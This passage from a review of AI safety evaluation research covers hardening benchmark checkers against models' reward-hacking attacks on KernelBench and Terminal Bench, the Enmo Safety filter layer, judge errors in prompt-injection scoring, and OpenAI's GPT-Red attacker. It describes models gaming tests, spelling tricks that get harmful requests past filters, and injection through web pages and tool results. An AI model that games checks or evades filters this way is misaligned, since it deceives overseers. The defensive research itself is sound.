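| KernelBench, attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, publicly reported tricks | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, valid solutions accepted | 98% | 98%, after a later correction |
| Terminal Bench, attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, publicly reported tricks | 50% | 39% |
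| Terminal Bench, valid solutions accepted | 76.1% | 65.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also carried out the publicly reported tricks and supplied the valid solutions in the table.

On KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a single reference solution to save computing time. That solution didn't use a standard function that many valid solutions need, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking the function. The final checker rejected every attack, but also every valid solution. To correct this, the researchers showed the fixer a valid solution that had failed and asked it to relax the rules as little as possible. Acceptance of valid solutions returned to 98%, and the checker still blocked all the test attacks.

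After five rounds, an earlier version of the checker blocked all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks, but it also rejected all of that model's valid solutions. When the researchers made the same correction to relax it, 61% of the attacks got through, so most of its apparent success had come from blocking too much.

On Terminal Bench, about 14% of the valid solutions that used to pass now fail. If the stricter checkers had blocked attacks at the same rate, the attack success rate would have fallen by about 7 points on the publicly reported tricks, all of which people discovered, and 6 points on Gemini's own attacks. It actually fell by 11 and 22 points. Over-strictness could therefore explain much of the improvement on the reported tricks, but not most of the improvement on Gemini's attacks.

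Repairs worked much better when the hacker could read the checker's code. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, the hacker couldn't read the code and the fixers didn't share repairs between tasks. The resulting repairs cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 76% to 20% but left Claude Opus 4.7's unchanged at 61%. When the hacker could read the code, both rates fell to 0%, even without sharing. A repair may therefore work against a stronger model from the same family and still do nothing against a different one. This supports giving external testers deep access, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the government institutes.

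The zero success rates on KernelBench are limited evidence. They come from one task, with 49 attacks by each model in the main test, and 0 successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The attackers also received no feedback from the repaired checker, so they couldn't adapt. And a checker is ordinary software, whose faults are easier to fix completely than a classifier's.

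Zhong and colleagues cite RvB, a 2026 system more closely related to safety classifiers, which uses a similar contest to improve jailbreak filters. They note that RvB has no solver to catch over-strict repairs.

### A clean holdout

A held-out set loses its value if developers keep choosing repairs that do well on it. Khan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) from Intel took care to avoid this in *Enmo Safety*. They built a layer of rules and instructions around chat models they couldn't retrain. The layer screens requests for signs of harm, adds safety guidance, marks outside text as untrusted and can replace a dangerous reply.

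A language model read the layer's failures and proposed changes. The researchers tested each change on a development set and kept it only if harm didn't rise, refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most two points, and at least one of the two fell. In later rounds they required that harm not rise on either of two models.

Four redesigns that the researchers wrote themselves failed this test. One used a shorter safety prompt for any request the rules hadn't flagged. With it, GPT-5.3-Codex's harmful replies on the development set rose from 2 to 8, because the full prompt had been preventing harm that the rules couldn't detect. Another redesign failed because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 3 harmful replies instead of 2.

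The researchers then ran the existing version, v12, on 290 items that no earlier step had used. They also ran the narrowly rejected redesign, but only for comparison. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | No added layer | v12 | Rejected redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, unsafe replies to 215 attacks | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, unsafe replies to 215 attacks | 5 | 4 | 0 |
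| Claude Haiku 4.5, refusals of 75 harmless prompts | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, refusals of 75 harmless prompts | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The rejected redesign did at least as well as v12 on every row. The researchers still didn't adopt it, because choosing a version based on its holdout results would turn the holdout into another development set. They would need fresh items to confirm the result. The evidence was also weak, since a 4-to-0 split in either direction would occur one time in eight even if the redesign were no safer than v12 on GPT-5.3-Codex. None of the differences between v12 and no added layer was statistically significant either.

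A later test on new items revealed a weakness that had not shown up in the holdout. When the rules found no sign of harm, the layer passed that result to the model with encouragement to complete the task. Simple spelling changes cut the share of attacks that the rules flagged from 38.7% to 0.4%, so disguised attacks received this encouragement. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 4 of 25 disguised harmful tasks with the layer on and none without it. A second model completed 7 with the layer on and 3 without it.

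Rewording the encouragement reduced these to 0 and 2, but the models then refused harmless tool tasks more often. The layer's encouragement was originally meant to reduce such refusals, so a fix for false alarms had created a vulnerability.

### How a faulty judge distorts the result

Before running the holdout, Khan and colleagues read through earlier failures and found two problems with the judge, the model or program that scores replies by deciding whether an attack succeeded or a model refused.

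In the prompt injection tests, the model had to summarise a message containing a hidden instruction. The judge often treated a summary that mentioned the instruction as evidence that the model had obeyed it. In the earlier results, the layer seemed to cut successful injections against GPT-5.3-Codex from 18% to 10%. With a corrected judge, that model obeyed no injection on the holdout, with or without the layer. The researchers concluded that the earlier difference was "largely a judging artefact".

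The other fault was that a simple program looked for refusals only in the opening of a reply, so it missed polite redirections. Its agreement with a language-model judge was hardly better than chance. On earlier items, it detected no refusals of harmless prompts by GPT-5.3-Codex without the layer, which left no room to measure an improvement. On the holdout, where a language model judged every reply, refusals fell from 13.3% without the layer to 5.3% with it. The items differed, but the old program might well have missed this improvement entirely.

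The formula for the measured attack success rate shows when each distortion occurs. Let *a* be the true rate, *f* the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes, and *h* the share of successes it misses. The measured rate is *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

If *f* and *h* stay the same after a repair, the measured improvement is the true improvement multiplied by (1 − *f* − *h*), so the judge makes the repair look weaker. Suppose a repair cuts the true rate from 4% to 1%, and the judge wrongly counts 10% of failed attacks as successes but misses no successful ones. The measured rate falls only from 13.6% to 10.9%. Evaluators would report a 20% reduction instead of 75%, and in a small test they might not detect the reduction.

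If the repair changes *f*, the judge's results can show an improvement when there is none. Suppose no attack ever succeeds, but the repaired model mentions hidden instructions less often in its summaries. The judge will then count fewer attacks as successful. Adding test items only makes this false result look more certain.

Developers can reduce the problem by having people read a sample of verdicts from both versions, including attacks that the judge counted as failures. When they correct the judge, they also need to rescore both versions, as Khan and colleagues did for the holdout. That study used no human labels, so the corrected judge may have other faults. Apollo Research's re-test of auto mode was less exposed to this problem because the testers had inserted the harmful steps themselves and only needed to check whether the classifier blocked them.

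### GPT-Red and the role of outsiders

A developer might seem to need fewer outside testers if a model can generate both new attacks and the training data to stop them. OpenAI has gone furthest in this direction. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an in-house automated attacker that helped the company find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a much larger automated attacker, GPT-Red.

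*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker, also called GPT-Red, learned through self-play. In each exercise, a defending model works on a task, and GPT-Red can change one thing the defender reads, such as a web page or an email. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender and studies the responses before submitting a final attack. Training rewards GPT-Red for valid attacks that succeed, and rewards the defender for resisting attacks and finishing the task.

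GPT-Red and the defenders it attacks improve together, so the attacks change as the defences improve. In early runs with one defender, GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Unlike the other repairs in this section, this one changed the main model instead of a filter or checker around it.

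According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the GPT-Red attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, while human participants succeeded in 13%. Part of its lead comes from trying many drafts. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test drafts on the target. They caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

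How well GPT-5.6 resists attacks depends heavily on how unfamiliar they are. GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in a message to the model, succeed only 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In a harder test, with attacks hidden in files and tool results, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and all of agentic coding from training. The model resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best one. Labelling errors may account for some of the failures, but resistance clearly carried over less well than one would expect from the 0.05% figure.

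GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, including one that the judge misgraded and the researchers corrected. But the participants wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to revise them.

GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. This test was adaptive, but GPT-5.6 had trained against the same attacker. In the tests Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks succeeded in 19% of runs against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex without Auto-review. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are still a good reason for OpenAI not to rely on its own attacker as the final test.

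Outsiders can also try attacks that the rules of the exercise don't allow. GPT-Red is allowed to change only a small part of what the defender reads, whereas CAISI broke into ChatGPT agent's sessions by combining prompt injection with software bugs. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks that elicit forbidden content from GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers can't use it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking its results.

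OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party testers alongside GPT-Red. The two could work well together because GPT-Red readily follows examples and general guidance about strategy. A developer could give GPT-Red one new attack from an outside team, have it produce thousands of variants, and train on those. The outside team could then test the result with a kind of attack it had not shared.
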